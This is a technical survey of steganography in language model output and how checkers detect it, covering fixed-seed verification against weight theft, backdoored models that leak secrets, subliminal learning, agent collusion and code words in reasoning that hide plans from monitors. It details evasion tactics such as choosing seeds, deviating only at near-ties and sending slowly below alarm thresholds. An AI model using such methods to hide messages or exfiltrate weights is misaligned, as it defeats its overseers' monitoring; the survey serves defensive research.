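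Exactness can also conflict with reliable delivery. If the receiver splits the text into different tokens from those the sender chose, the message is garbled. Yan and colleagues compare six remedies. Three guarantee that the message arrives intact but alter the distribution, which a checker could detect. Two preserve the distribution but allow occasional errors. Only SyncPool achieves both, and it takes more computation than the fastest alternatives. Flawed implementations, covered in the previous section, introduce further differences that the proofs do not account for.

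The argument also assumes that honest sampling uses random bits, whereas real samplers use pseudorandom ones. With a cryptographic generator this makes no practical difference, because both kinds of bits pass every efficient test. With a weak generator, a test could in principle detect the generator's flaws in honest text and flag text that lacks them. The encoder's output would then look too random, as encrypted data hidden in images do.

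An undetectable payload cannot on average exceed the text's entropy, however good the encoder is. Zamir points out, for example, that nobody can hide a message undetectably in the output of a deterministic model, since any change to its only possible answer is visible.

Hopper and colleagues give a related limit based on the most likely output. Suppose this output has a probability of 1/8 and a sender wants to hide 4 bits, so there are 16 possible messages. The receiver must be able to tell the messages apart, so the output can stand for only one of them. Averaged over random messages, it can appear at most 1/16 of the time, half as often as it should. A checker with enough samples would notice the shortage.

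In Gaure and colleagues' data, about 40 percent of positions had only one possible token, so they could carry no hidden data. At an average of 1.15 bits per token, a 500-token answer could carry at most about 72 bytes. Zamir's scheme hides a payload proportional to the answer's length, but with fewer bits per token. In one example, several sentences of an email to a professor contained 10 hidden bits, enough for the writer's initials.

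Zamir also requires a minimum amount of entropy in each answer. If an answer is likely to recur, an examiner can ask the same question repeatedly and measure how often each version appears. A scheme can therefore safely alter only answers that are unlikely to recur.

The key has to remain secret, because a checker who obtains it can extract the message, which is the best possible matched test. Preventing the two parties from sharing a key beforehand is not enough to rule out undetectable messages, however. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper describe protocols for parties who have never met or exchanged a secret. These protocols are impossible if the checker has unlimited computing power, so their security is purely computational.

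Finally, the cryptography has to be sound. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. If researchers find an efficient way to tell a cipher's output from coin flips, text sampled with that output loses its guarantee. The text may still escape detection, because it may reveal too little about the bits for the attack to work. The sender can also change ciphers, but a checker who has kept old messages can apply the attack to them.

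### Rewriting and other evidence

These proofs concern detection from the text and do not guarantee that the message survives if a warden changes the text. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden who replaces every output with a fresh draw from the honest distribution destroys all the hidden information. This works equally well against any encoder, even a perfectly secure one, and the warden does not have to detect anything first.

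To get any protection against changes, they have to restrict the warden, who in their model may only replace a document with a sufficiently similar one. For any particular replacement, there is some probability that an honest document is similar enough for the warden to swap it. Let δ be the largest such probability. If δ is 1, the warden can always send the same document, and no information gets through. If δ is less than 1, a scheme that works for all covers can reliably deliver at most log₂(1/δ) bits per document, which is 2 bits when δ is 1/4. Zamir's scheme is not very robust even to ordinary edits, which Zamir lists as an open problem.

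A proof also covers only what its definition of the channel includes. Hopper and colleagues allow a "document" to be almost anything, such as a pause between words or a computer's access to its hard drive. A proof about the wording of answers does not cover when the sender wrote them, how many there were or what the server was doing at the time. A checker with that information may still detect the hidden message.

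### Why a universal test does not help

Mathematicians have defined a single test that is at least as sensitive as every computable test, apart from a constant. The idea goes back to the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf, who in 1966 defined a random infinite sequence as one that passes every test of a certain computable kind. He proved that one universal test can replace them all.

Shen describes the version for finite strings, which uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a very low complexity, because a short program can print them. Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. For a string x of n bits, the universal test measures

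d(x) = n − C(x|n)

where C(x|n) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given n. The result is the number of bits that the best possible compression would save. No more than about one string in a million can be shorter by 20 bits or more, so a high value is strong evidence against randomness, whatever the pattern behind it.

No computer can calculate the length of the shortest program that prints a string for every string. A checker could run all the programs shorter than the string side by side and wait for one of them to print it. If one does, the string is compressible. But some programs will still be running, and there is no general way to know whether they will ever finish. The test can therefore eventually show that a string is not random, but it can never prove that a string is random.

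Practical compression programs search for some of the same patterns. Shen notes that the chance of a program shortening a random file by 12 bytes is at most about 256⁻¹², or one in 10²⁹. But properly encrypted data do not compress. If a checker sets a time limit on the universal test, it becomes an efficient test, so the cryptographic argument applies to it too.

The universal test matches any other test only to within a fixed number of bits, which depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. For a short answer, that number may be larger than all the evidence in the text.

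Even a checker who could compute the universal test would get misleading results. As Goldreich points out, a deterministic program cannot turn a short seed into a string of high Kolmogorov complexity. If an honest sampler draws a million bits from a generator with a 64-bit seed, a short program containing the generator and the seed can print them, so the universal test rejects them. If a payload is fully compressed and then encrypted into a million bits, those bits have no such short description, so they pass.

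## What changes when the checker knows the random seed?

A checker who knows the seed can work out which token an honest sampler would have picked at each position and compare it with the token the server sent. This test is much stricter than checking whether a text is typical of the model. A sender can hide very little from it, however good the encoder is, but the test works only if the sender cannot choose or influence the seed.

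### From typical tokens to required tokens

In the earlier example, the sampler drew 0.63 and therefore picked "blue". A perfect encoder replaces that draw with encrypted bits and might pick "red" instead. Over many texts it picks the three colours exactly as often as the model would, so no test on the text alone can catch it. But a checker who knows the seed can reproduce the draw of 0.63 and see that the word should have been "blue".

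The encoder's picks don't depend on the recorded seed, so they match the honest picks only by chance. For the three colours, this happens 38 percent of the time, so the chance of a match at ten such positions in a row is about one in 16,000.

The argument that no efficient test can catch a good encoder depends on honest text looking random to the checker, but that text doesn't look random to a checker who has the recorded seed. If computers reproduced their calculations exactly, each combination of prompt, settings and seed would have only one honest answer. That answer would have no entropy for the checker, so it couldn't carry an undetectable payload.

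### The check, step by step

Rinberg and colleagues call for a separate verification server, which holds a trusted copy of the model. Fixed-seed verification then takes five steps:

1. The system that passes messages between users and the model logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the versions of the model and the code.
2. The verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers.
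3. It runs the model once over each prompt and answer together, which gives the probabilities at every position.
4. It uses the seed to recreate the sampler's random numbers and recomputes the pick at every position.
5. It compares these picks with the tokens in the answer and scores any mismatches.

In step 3 the model reads the answer the user received instead of writing a new one. In a new answer, a single different token would change the context for everything after it. For example, "The cat sat on" and "The cat sat beside" lead to different sentences. Reading is also three to ten times faster than writing, according to Rinberg and colleagues, because the model can process all the positions in parallel.

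The checker's random sample can be small, and the size needed does not depend on how many answers the service sends in total. If 1 percent of answers carry a message, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least 100.

### Why honest runs still differ

Computers round the result of every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 plus 0.8 rounds to 1,001.

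A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. Servers process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, *LLM-42*, 2026). Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified changes in server load, and therefore in batch size, as the main reason the same request gets different answers. Different processors and software add further variation.

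These errors are tiny and change a token only when two candidates are almost tied. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times and arranged the answers in a tree that branched wherever they diverged. About 95 percent of the points in the tree had only one continuation, and nearly all the others had two. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own hardware, 99.8 percent of the points had only one continuation. In *DiFR*, Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98 percent of tokens matched between a provider and a checker with the same seed.

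### A score that allows for rounding

The checker therefore needs to distinguish a near tie from a token that should have lost clearly. For a Gumbel-max sampler, Karvonen and colleagues measure how far the token in the answer fell short of the expected winner:

δ = (z_v + T g_v) − (z_s + T g_s)

Here v is the token the checker expects, s is the token the server sent, and T is the temperature. For each of these tokens, z is the logit and g is the random number the seed produces. The score is zero when the tokens match.

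In the earlier Gumbel-max example, "red", "blue" and "green" had totals of −0.60, −0.17 and −1.10, so the sampler had to pick "blue". δ is 0.43 if the answer contains "red" instead, and 0.93 if it contains "green". If rounding shifts each total by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, "red" would overtake "blue" about once in 850 runs, and "green" less than once in ten billion.

For an inverse transform sampler, the checker looks at how close the random draw was to the chosen token's interval. If "red" covers 0 to 0.5, choosing "red" is a plausible honest error when the draw was 0.501, but not when it was 0.63.

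Karvonen and colleagues averaged these scores over batches of tokens to see how quickly they revealed various faults, using three models and about a million tokens for each setup. Reliably detecting a wrong seed took 100 to 500 tokens. This result bears most directly on hidden messages, because a sampler with the wrong seed, like a perfect encoder, produces tokens that follow the model's distribution but do not match the recorded seed. Detecting a model with 4-bit weights took about as many tokens, and detecting a slight loss of precision in the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000.

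A fault that affected fewer tokens was harder to detect. In one experiment, the sampler worked normally 99 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random among the model's top two tokens in one version, or its top 32 in another, as an encoder might if it used one token in a hundred. The average score detected both versions on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it failed to detect the two-token version when the honest data came from several kinds of hardware, because the mismatches in that honest data were larger. A score that gave more weight to rare, large mismatches did detect it.

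The same experiments show why the seed matters. A checker without it can measure how probable the tokens are on average, but Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by adjusting the temperature of an altered model until the average was right. The fixed-seed score still detected the alteration. Another approach compares the model's internal calculations with the checker's. It is very sensitive to changes in the model but does not check the sampler, so a sender could write any text, run the genuine model over it and report genuine internal values.

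### The weight-theft game

Rinberg and colleagues set a limit that applies to every encoder a thief might use. They describe the theft of a model's weights as a game between a warden and two accomplices. The sender, inside the server, receives a random seed and a string of random bits that stands for the weights, then writes an answer. The warden, who also knows the seed, decides whether to flag it. If the answer gets past the warden, the receiver, outside the server, tries to reconstruct the bits, and the pair win only if every bit is right. The receiver knows the seed in one version of the game but not in a harder version. A good warden rarely flags honest answers and leaves the pair almost no chance of doing better than a blind guess.

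The limit comes from counting. At each position, the warden accepts only tokens that rounding errors could plausibly have produced. If A is this set of acceptable tokens, the sender's choice can convey at most

log₂ |A| bits

where |A| is the number of tokens in the set. One acceptable token conveys nothing, two convey one bit and eight convey three. Adding up the bits over all positions limits the whole answer, whatever code the accomplices use.

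The warden's threshold determines how many tokens are in the set. In the example with "blue", a warden who accepts tokens with at least a 1 percent chance of winning through rounding errors accepts only "blue", so the position conveys nothing. A warden who accepts a chance of 0.1 percent also accepts "red", and the position can convey one bit. Stricter thresholds leave less room for a message but flag more honestly generated tokens.

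A checker who knows the seed can greatly reduce how much hidden data an answer can carry. Suppose, for simplicity, that 2 percent of tokens allow two choices and the rest allow only one. Each token can then carry 0.02 bits on average, so a 500-token answer can carry about 10 bits. Without the seed check, the entropy that Gaure and colleagues measured would allow about 575 bits. At 10 bits per answer, stealing a one-terabyte model would take 800 billion answers, but stealing a 128-bit encryption key would take only 13.

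Rinberg and colleagues prove a bound of this form, with a small added margin, for a receiver who does not know the seed and a sender who has little time to search for favourable wording. A sender with more time could steer the text towards passages with more near ties. The proof also assumes that ties occur independently, which may not be true of real text. They present another theorem as stronger, but with the same numbers its printed formula gives 0.86 bits per token, 43 times higher, so the formula probably contains a mistake.

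### What the experiment found

Rinberg and colleagues generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They used four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. Their score was poorly calibrated for about 0.1 percent of honest tokens, which looked as suspicious as possible. They therefore added a second criterion, the token's rank in the model's own order of preference, and sorted tokens into three classes:

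| Class | Fixed-seed score | Rank by logit | Most it can convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Above the threshold | Any | log₂ of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | Below the threshold | Near the top, for example in the top 8 | 3 bits for a top 8 |
| Dangerous | Below the threshold | Lower | log₂ of the whole vocabulary |

For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited a sender to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum rate for hidden data, a slowdown of more than 200 times. If a server sent about a terabyte of text a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results only slightly.

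The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as both 10⁻² (1 percent) and 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent). The lower figure is probably right, since the graphs show the rate in percent. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. At the lower rate, an honest 500-token answer has about a 5 percent chance of containing a token classed as dangerous, compared with over 99 percent at the higher rate.

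The size of the slowdown also depends on the baseline. A sender who can choose any token in the vocabulary conveys about 16 bits per token, the theoretical maximum, but produces gibberish. Half a percent of that is 0.08 bits. A perfect encoder that writes ordinary text could send roughly 1.15 bits per token, based on Gaure and colleagues' measurements on a different model, so its slowdown to 0.08 bits is closer to 14 times.

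*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that a sender who also controls the prompts can use adversarial ones to double the capacity, which reduces the slowdown from 200 times to about 100 times.

### Adding up the evidence over many answers

The 0.5 percent figure describes honest traffic, where few tokens are suspicious. A sender could choose suspicious tokens far more often without ever setting off an alarm that responds only to dangerous tokens. Rinberg and colleagues let operators decide how to combine the scores.

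In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a sender who did not know the seed and chose among tokens to which the model assigned almost equal probability. The sender conveyed an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, and an alarm set to respond to the first dangerous token detected none of it. The same alarm flagged nearly every honest stream of 250 answers.

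Those false alarms also help settle the disputed rate. In one comparison, 1.6 percent of the honest streams from Llama 3.2 3B raised no alarm, which implies that only about four of the 250 answers contained a dangerous token. At a rate of 1 percent per token, most of the answers would have contained one.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced the alarm with an e-process, the running bet described earlier. For each of seven thresholds, the checker records whether an answer contains a mismatch with a gap above that threshold. Betting on mismatches of any size would not work well, because 41 to 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one. The checker learns how often each of the seven events normally happens from honest answers collected while the server is known to be clean. It then bets that the events have become more common and raises an alarm when the average winnings reach 200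 times the stake. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the monitoring lasts.

They tested this against the same sender and against one who knew the seed. The second sender could see which tokens were nearly tied and deviated only at those tokens, where honest mismatches also occur. The table shows the results over 1,000 streams of up to 250 answers.

| Model | Honest tokens that mismatched | Answers needed to catch a sender without the seed (median) | Streams caught when the sender knew the seed |
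|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.40% | 6 | 100% at 0.036 bits per token, 0% at 0.007 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 100% at 0.047 bits per token, 6% at 0.010 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 2% at 0.046 bits per token, 0% at 0.010 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0% at 0.030 bits per token, 0% at 0.007 |

The e-process detected the sender without the seed in every stream and raised no false alarms. The sender with the seed could avoid detection by sending slowly, or by using a model whose honest runs varied a lot. OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. A rounding error may change which part a token goes through, and so have a larger effect than in other models, but four models are too few to show that this caused the difference between models.

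At 0.030 bits per token, the sender on Qwen3-30B-A3B could have sent about 2,100 bits in 250 answers without detection. That rate is far too slow for stealing weights, but 2,100 bits is enough for sixteen 128-bit keys. The streams for each model all came from reshuffling one set of 250 answers, so the detection rates may differ on other traffic. The limit on false alarms holds only while the prompts, hardware and software resemble those in the honest sample. The receivers in these tests needed the probabilities of the top tokens as well as the text. Some large providers do not supply those probabilities, but a slower code could work from the text alone.

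### Removing the rounding differences

If the checker could reproduce the server's calculations exactly, every acceptable set would contain one token and the limit would fall to zero. A single mismatch would then prove a fault or a deliberate change.

Thinking Machines Lab made model outputs exactly reproducible on fixed hardware, using software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that this slows the inference engine SGLang by 61.5 percent in the original version and 34.35 percent in LMSYS's own. In *LLM-42*, the server generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in a fixed order before releasing them, and goes back to correct any that differ. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service whose answers can be reproduced exactly, so anyone who disputes an answer can regenerate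 it and check whether the two match.

Rinberg and colleagues suggest an easier, partial remedy for servers that cannot reproduce calculations exactly. When several tokens are nearly tied, the server could choose among them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would shrink the set of acceptable tokens.

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to rerun the model. In *Sable* (2026), the server proves that it ran exactly the model it committed to and made the right sampling decisions. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), designed for commercial services, commits the provider to a sampling rule but tolerates small numerical differences. Two honest runs may therefore produce different tokens, which leaves a sender some room to hide a message.

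Faster ways of generating text can leave more room to hide a message. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. Some versions accept any sufficiently likely proposal, so more than one token may be valid. Neither Rinberg and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested their methods on speculative decoding.

### What the checker has to trust

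Fixed-seed verification works only if the logged answers match the ones that were sent. An intruder who can log an unaltered answer while sending a different one will escape detection. Rinberg and colleagues propose storing cryptographic fingerprints of every record in several independent systems, so that an intruder would have to compromise all of them. The checker must also select answers unpredictably, or a sender could hide messages only in answers that won't be checked.

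The verification server needs protection from the same intruder. It can run simpler and slower code than the main servers, and it needs to send out little more than its verdicts, so operators can isolate it almost completely. An outsider cannot do the check without a copy of the model's weights.

The method also assumes that information can leave only through the text. A server could send every required token and still hide a message in the delays between them, as in the timing channels described earlier.

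The hardest assumption to test is that the sender did not choose the seed. A sender who can set it can use an encrypted payload as the seed, and every token will then match the log. A 32-bit seed carries about three times the 10 bits in the simplified calculation. A randomness test on the logged seeds would not detect this, because encrypted payloads look just like random seeds.

A sender who can discard outputs can hide a message even when the random number generator is perfect. Suppose the sender and receiver share a secret function that turns any text into a three-bit number. The sender generates answers with fresh random seeds until one gives the next three bits of the encrypted payload, which takes eight attempts on average, and sends only that one. The seeds in the log all came from a good generator, and the selection leaves no visible pattern because the payload looks random, so only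 a record of the discarded attempts would reveal the message.

Rinberg and colleagues therefore require a trusted system to generate the seeds, link each seed to a request, and limit and record retries. They recommend long seeds, which the system expands with a secret key so that nobody can search for useful ones in advance. In their main description of the threat, outside users can choose seeds, but their detailed assumptions rule this out. Ruling it out is safer, because an accomplice who can choose both the prompt and the seed can look for combinations with many near ties.

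*Sable* shows another way to stop the server from choosing the seed. The seed is a cryptographic hash of a random number from the client, a commitment to the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings. A checker can recompute the seed from these inputs, and the server cannot try a different seed without changing one of them.

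## What if the model, and not the sampler, carries the signal?

Tests of the sampler miss a message that the model puts into its probabilities, because the sampler is still working correctly. Checkers have to look for other evidence, such as the model's internal calculations or who benefits from the text.

Suppose a model is trained to favour "red" when a secret bit in its prompt is 0 and "blue" when it is 1. When the bit is 0, the probabilities of "red", "blue" and "green" might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A checker who runs the same model on the same prompt also gets 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the uniform numbers pass every test. The output also passes fixed-seed verification, because each token is the one the recorded seed produces.

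A checker who compares the text with the original model will find too many "reds". But any further training (fine-tuning) changes a model's probabilities, so the test shows only that someone changed the model, not that it is sending a message.

### Fine-tuned models that leak a secret

*Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* studies an attack on organisations that run a freely available model on their own computers to keep their data private. The attacker has already tampered with the model so that, when a prompt contains a secret, the model encodes it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking answer. The attacker then reads the secret from whatever the organisation publishes.

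In the experiments, the secret was four letters long, or 32 bits. A fixed rule split the vocabulary into two halves, one for 0 and one for 1, and the model learned to pick each of 32 tokens from the half that matched the next bit. An older scheme, TrojanStego, split the vocabulary by whether a token's ID number was odd or even, and a simple classifier could learn that rule perfectly from examples. The newer rule divides the model's embedding space, in which tokens with similar uses are close together, along a boundary set by a secret seed.

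The new rule was harder to work out from the text and often easier for the model to learn. In one setup, the share of secrets sent with no wrong bits rose from 17 to 30 percent for Llama 8B and from 24 to 43 percent for Ministral 8B.

The researchers also calculated that the probabilities need to change only slightly. Suppose the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the code requires the second. Making them equally likely, at about 0.4 each, gives a KL divergence of only 0.026 nats from the original distribution. That is nearly the same as for the three-colour encoder, which a checker could detect in about 500 tokens. A checker could therefore detect this change too, but ordinary fine-tuning typically causes a larger one, so detecting it is only weak evidence of a hidden message.

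The paper gives this figure for a code that carries 10 bits per token, but the figure seems too optimistic. Such a code needs 1,024 groups of tokens, and two likely tokens can belong to at most two of them, so the code would usually require a much less likely token. The models that the researchers actually trained sent one bit per token. Their divergence was larger but still typical of heavy fine-tuning.

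Another possible clue is lower capability. The tampered models lost 9 to 33 percentage points on average on standard benchmarks. When ordinary instructions made up a quarter of the training data, the models could still send secrets, but the loss fell to 3 to 12 points in three of the four training setups.

### Reading the secret from the model's activations

A checker with access to the model can examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The secret should be easier to find in the activations while the model is spelling it out, because every word then depends on the secret, whereas an honest summary depends on it little.

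To test this, the researchers put 1,000 known secrets into prompts and recorded the activations while the model answered. They then trained probes (simple classifiers or regressions) to predict the secrets from the activations, and repeated the process with the original model.

One kind of probe predicted each of the secret's 32 bits, which requires knowing which tokens stand for 0 and 1. In the last layer of the fine-tuned models, these probes were usually 95 to 100 percent accurate, compared with around 60 percent in the original models. The paper reports that the largest improvement was 33 percent. The other kind of probe predicted the secret's position in embedding space and did not require that mapping. It also found the secret more easily in the fine-tuned models, but the difference was smaller.

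The signal remained when the researchers mixed ordinary instructions into the training data. It also partly remained in a control where they scrambled the message so that nobody could decode it from the text. The probes that did not need the code still worked in most cases, but the bit probes worked in only three of eight.

Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026), in *Now You (Still) See Me*, tested a linear probe and a small neural network on five tampered models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They set the threshold so that the original models would exceed it about 5 percent of the time, and counted a model as detected only if every layer they examined exceeded it. Each kind of probe missed one model, but together they detected all five.

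Versions trained to avoid detection escaped both kinds of probe. But when Westphal and colleagues gave every prompt the same sentence structure and changed only the task, both kinds detected all five models. They explain that these models had mixed the secret with incidental details of the prompt's wording, so a probe could not easily separate the two. Fixing the structure left much less variation in wording to hide the secret.

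The 5 percent threshold came from the original models, so it does not show how often the probes would flag a model fine-tuned for an innocent purpose. Such training might make parts of the prompt easier to read from the activations. The checker also has to guess what kind of secret the model might be leaking before planting examples of it.

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pass on information that nobody deliberately encoded. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on data that seem unrelated to the trait.

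In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) repeated the experiment with two other models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They kept only answers made up entirely of whole numbers below 1,000, and collected 30,000 of these for each animal. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the model without the instruction, on these answers. The student became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

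Hadley and Gultepe report that Cloud and colleagues could not identify the teacher's preferred animal from the numbers, either by asking other language models to judge them or by showing a model hundreds or thousands of examples at once. Hadley and Gultepe also found no sign of the animal in the original model's activations as it read the numbers. The gradients, which show how training on the data would change the model, gave a partial signal when the teacher's preference came from a direct change to its activations, but none when it came from an instruction.

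A randomness test would not help, because even a model with no special preference produces biased "random" numbers. But the teacher's numbers differ statistically from the ordinary model's. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found that the average surprise, −log p, of the numbers was 0.516 with the model's default instructions and 0.410 with the teacher's. A checker who knew the teacher's instructions could therefore detect the numbers with a likelihood ratio test.

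Hu and colleagues also found a way to recover those instructions. In theory, the instructions that make the data most probable are the ones that produced them, because the KL divergence is then zero. The method, called SALVE, has three steps:

1. Replace the model's instructions with a set of adjustable numbers, and tune them until the data are as probable as possible.
2. Ask the model to put these tuned "instructions" into words.
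3. Build up the wording sentence by sentence, keeping the versions that make the data most probable.

The researchers ran SALVE five times on data for each of four animals, and it identified the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. An earlier method that also has the model put the tuned numbers into words succeeded 17 times, while seven other search methods never succeeded. SALVE sometimes found the trait even in data that had not changed the student's preferences.

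In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) investigated which feature of the numbers carries the trait. They counted how often the teacher started its answer with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number independently at those frequencies. In versions of Pythia-160M, a small model, these lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the original effect. In OLMo-1B, they passed on only 5 to 36 percent. Earlier studies of larger models, including GPT-4.1 nano, had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect. Number frequencies may therefore carry much of the signal from some models and very little from others.

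Researchers also disagree about when the effect occurs. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that if a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. This suggested that the two models had to have the same starting weights. But Tang and colleagues found some transfer, though usually much weaker, between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs.

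*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links subliminal learning to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues also observed the effect when they trained all of a model's weights.

Many of the proposed defences require the checker to know which trait to look for. Egan and colleagues avoid this by having the same teacher produce data for several different tasks and training a separate copy of the student on each. The skills the copies learn vary from task to task, but a hidden trait should change all of them in much the same way. For any direction v in which the weights could change, the researchers measure

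ρ(v) = variance of the change along v / (average change along v)²

ρ should be low for a trait and high for a skill that only some tasks require. The method finds the most consistent direction, and the checker exaggerates the model's change along it to see what new topics appear in its output. In tests with animal preferences, this revealed the animal without anyone specifying what to look for. But the method always returns some direction, so the checker still has to judge whether it represents a trait.

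### Coordination between agents

Two agents can coordinate even if nothing looks unusual about either one's output. Suppose agents A and B each make a series of choices between two equally good options, recorded as 0 or 1, and both secretly follow the same list of coin flips:

| Agent | Choices |
|---|---|
| A | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| B | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |

Each sequence is genuinely random, so it passes every test as often as it should. But two independent sequences should agree only about half the time, and these always agree. If they were independent, the chance of 20 agreements in a row would be about one in a million.

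A checker can also find the match with an ordinary test battery. The *User's Guide* to SPRNG, a set of random number generators for parallel computing, describes interleaving two streams and testing the result as a single sequence. In this example, interleaving gives 1100111100001100. If each agent contributes 500 bits, the combined sequence has about 250 runs instead of the expected 500, so it fails the runs test. Placing one sequence after the other would not reveal the match, because the matching bits would be 500 places apart.

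Joint tests can miss more complicated relationships. If B copies A after a delay, the checker has to try different delays. With three agents, A and B could choose at random while C picks 1 when their choices differ and 0 when they match. Any two of these sequences are independent, but together they determine the third. Among 20 agents there are 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups in total, so a checker cannot easily test them all.

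A shared key can defeat joint tests. If B flips some of A's bits according to an encrypted stream, the two sequences look independent to anyone without the key, because an efficient test that detected the connection would also break the cipher.

Joint tests can also raise false alarms. Two trading agents that read the same news may make similar choices without coordinating, and two servers that happen to start with the same seed will make identical random draws.

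A checker could remove the effect of shared news by using each agent's own model and full prompt to convert its choices into uniform numbers. But if the coordination comes from the models' probabilities, this conversion removes it too. In that case the samplers' draws are independent, so the checker has to compare the choices themselves and account for shared information another way.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes Colosseum, an auditing framework that looks for statistical links between agents' behaviour over time. Other methods examine the agents' activations. *Beyond the Transcript* (2026) tests one such monitor on agents bidding in simulated auctions. The monitor combines how unusual an agent's activations are with how much its private internal state affects its bids. The average AUC was 0.993 when all the agents used the same model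 and 0.854 when they used different ones.

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), researchers trained linear probes to tell colluding agents from honest ones. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that in such experiments every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so the probes might have detected the instruction rather than the decision to follow it. In a new experiment, all the agents received the same prompt and chose freely whether to collude. The probes could still identify the colluders, even from messages the colluders wrote before saying anything suspicious in public.

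### Measuring who can use a message

Statistical tests are especially hard to apply to the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model might use private code words there to hide its plans from a human or automated monitor. A checker would need examples of honest reasoning to learn what it looks like, but couldn't identify them without already knowing which reasoning is honest.

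Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose a definition that needs no cover distribution. They compare how much a message helps its receiver with how much it helps a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The checker chooses a task and measures how well each performs with and without the message:

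I = U(with the message) − U(without the message)

Here U is the best score that the receiver or sentinel can achieve, for example the share of correct answers. The steganographic gap is

Δ = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing Δ by I_receiver gives the normalised gap, the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel misses. Suppose both get 50 percent of the answers right without the message. With the message, the receiver gets 90 percent and the sentinel 60 percent. The benefits are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 30 points and the normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75.

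The gap depends on what a message does, not on how it is worded, so it could in principle reveal even a perfect encoder. The amount of hidden data also matters less than in a statistical test, because a single hidden bit can produce a large gap if it determines the right answer, and thousands of irrelevant bits produce none.

Anwar and colleagues simulated hidden reasoning in their main experiments because they considered current models' ability to hide it too limited. In one experiment, they trained models to track a coin through a series of flips. Some models learned to use code words in their reasoning, such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. The sentinel was another model from the same experiment.

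| Code words the receiver used | Code words the sentinel knew | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two for heads, two for tails | None | 0.92 |
| Two for heads, two for tails | One for heads, one for tails | 0.29 |
| One for heads, one for tails | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to write its reasoning in a cipher while planting a backdoor in a program. The checker had to find the secret input that would trigger the backdoor. The gap grew as the model received more training in the cipher.

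A third experiment tested a code that anyone could read. A model summarised loan applications and learned to use a positive or negative tone to show which decision it should make later. The original model and the trained one could both use the tone to predict about 88 percent of the decisions correctly. There was no positive gap, so by this definition the summaries were not steganographic.

A code can also hide some information while leaving the rest readable, so a checker who chooses the wrong task will miss the message. When the researchers scrambled the words in solutions to maths problems but left the digits alone, the sentinel could still use the solutions to find the answers, and the gap was close to zero. The gap was large when the task was to tell whether the text mentioned being tested, because the sentinel could no longer do this.

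The method also requires the checker to run the receiver. The checker can do this when a model writes reasoning for its own use, since the same model is both sender and receiver, but not when the message is for an unknown person outside the organisation, as in the theft of a model's weights. The checker must also be able to replay the message and observe its effects safely, and will miss a message that the receiver acts on only after the test.

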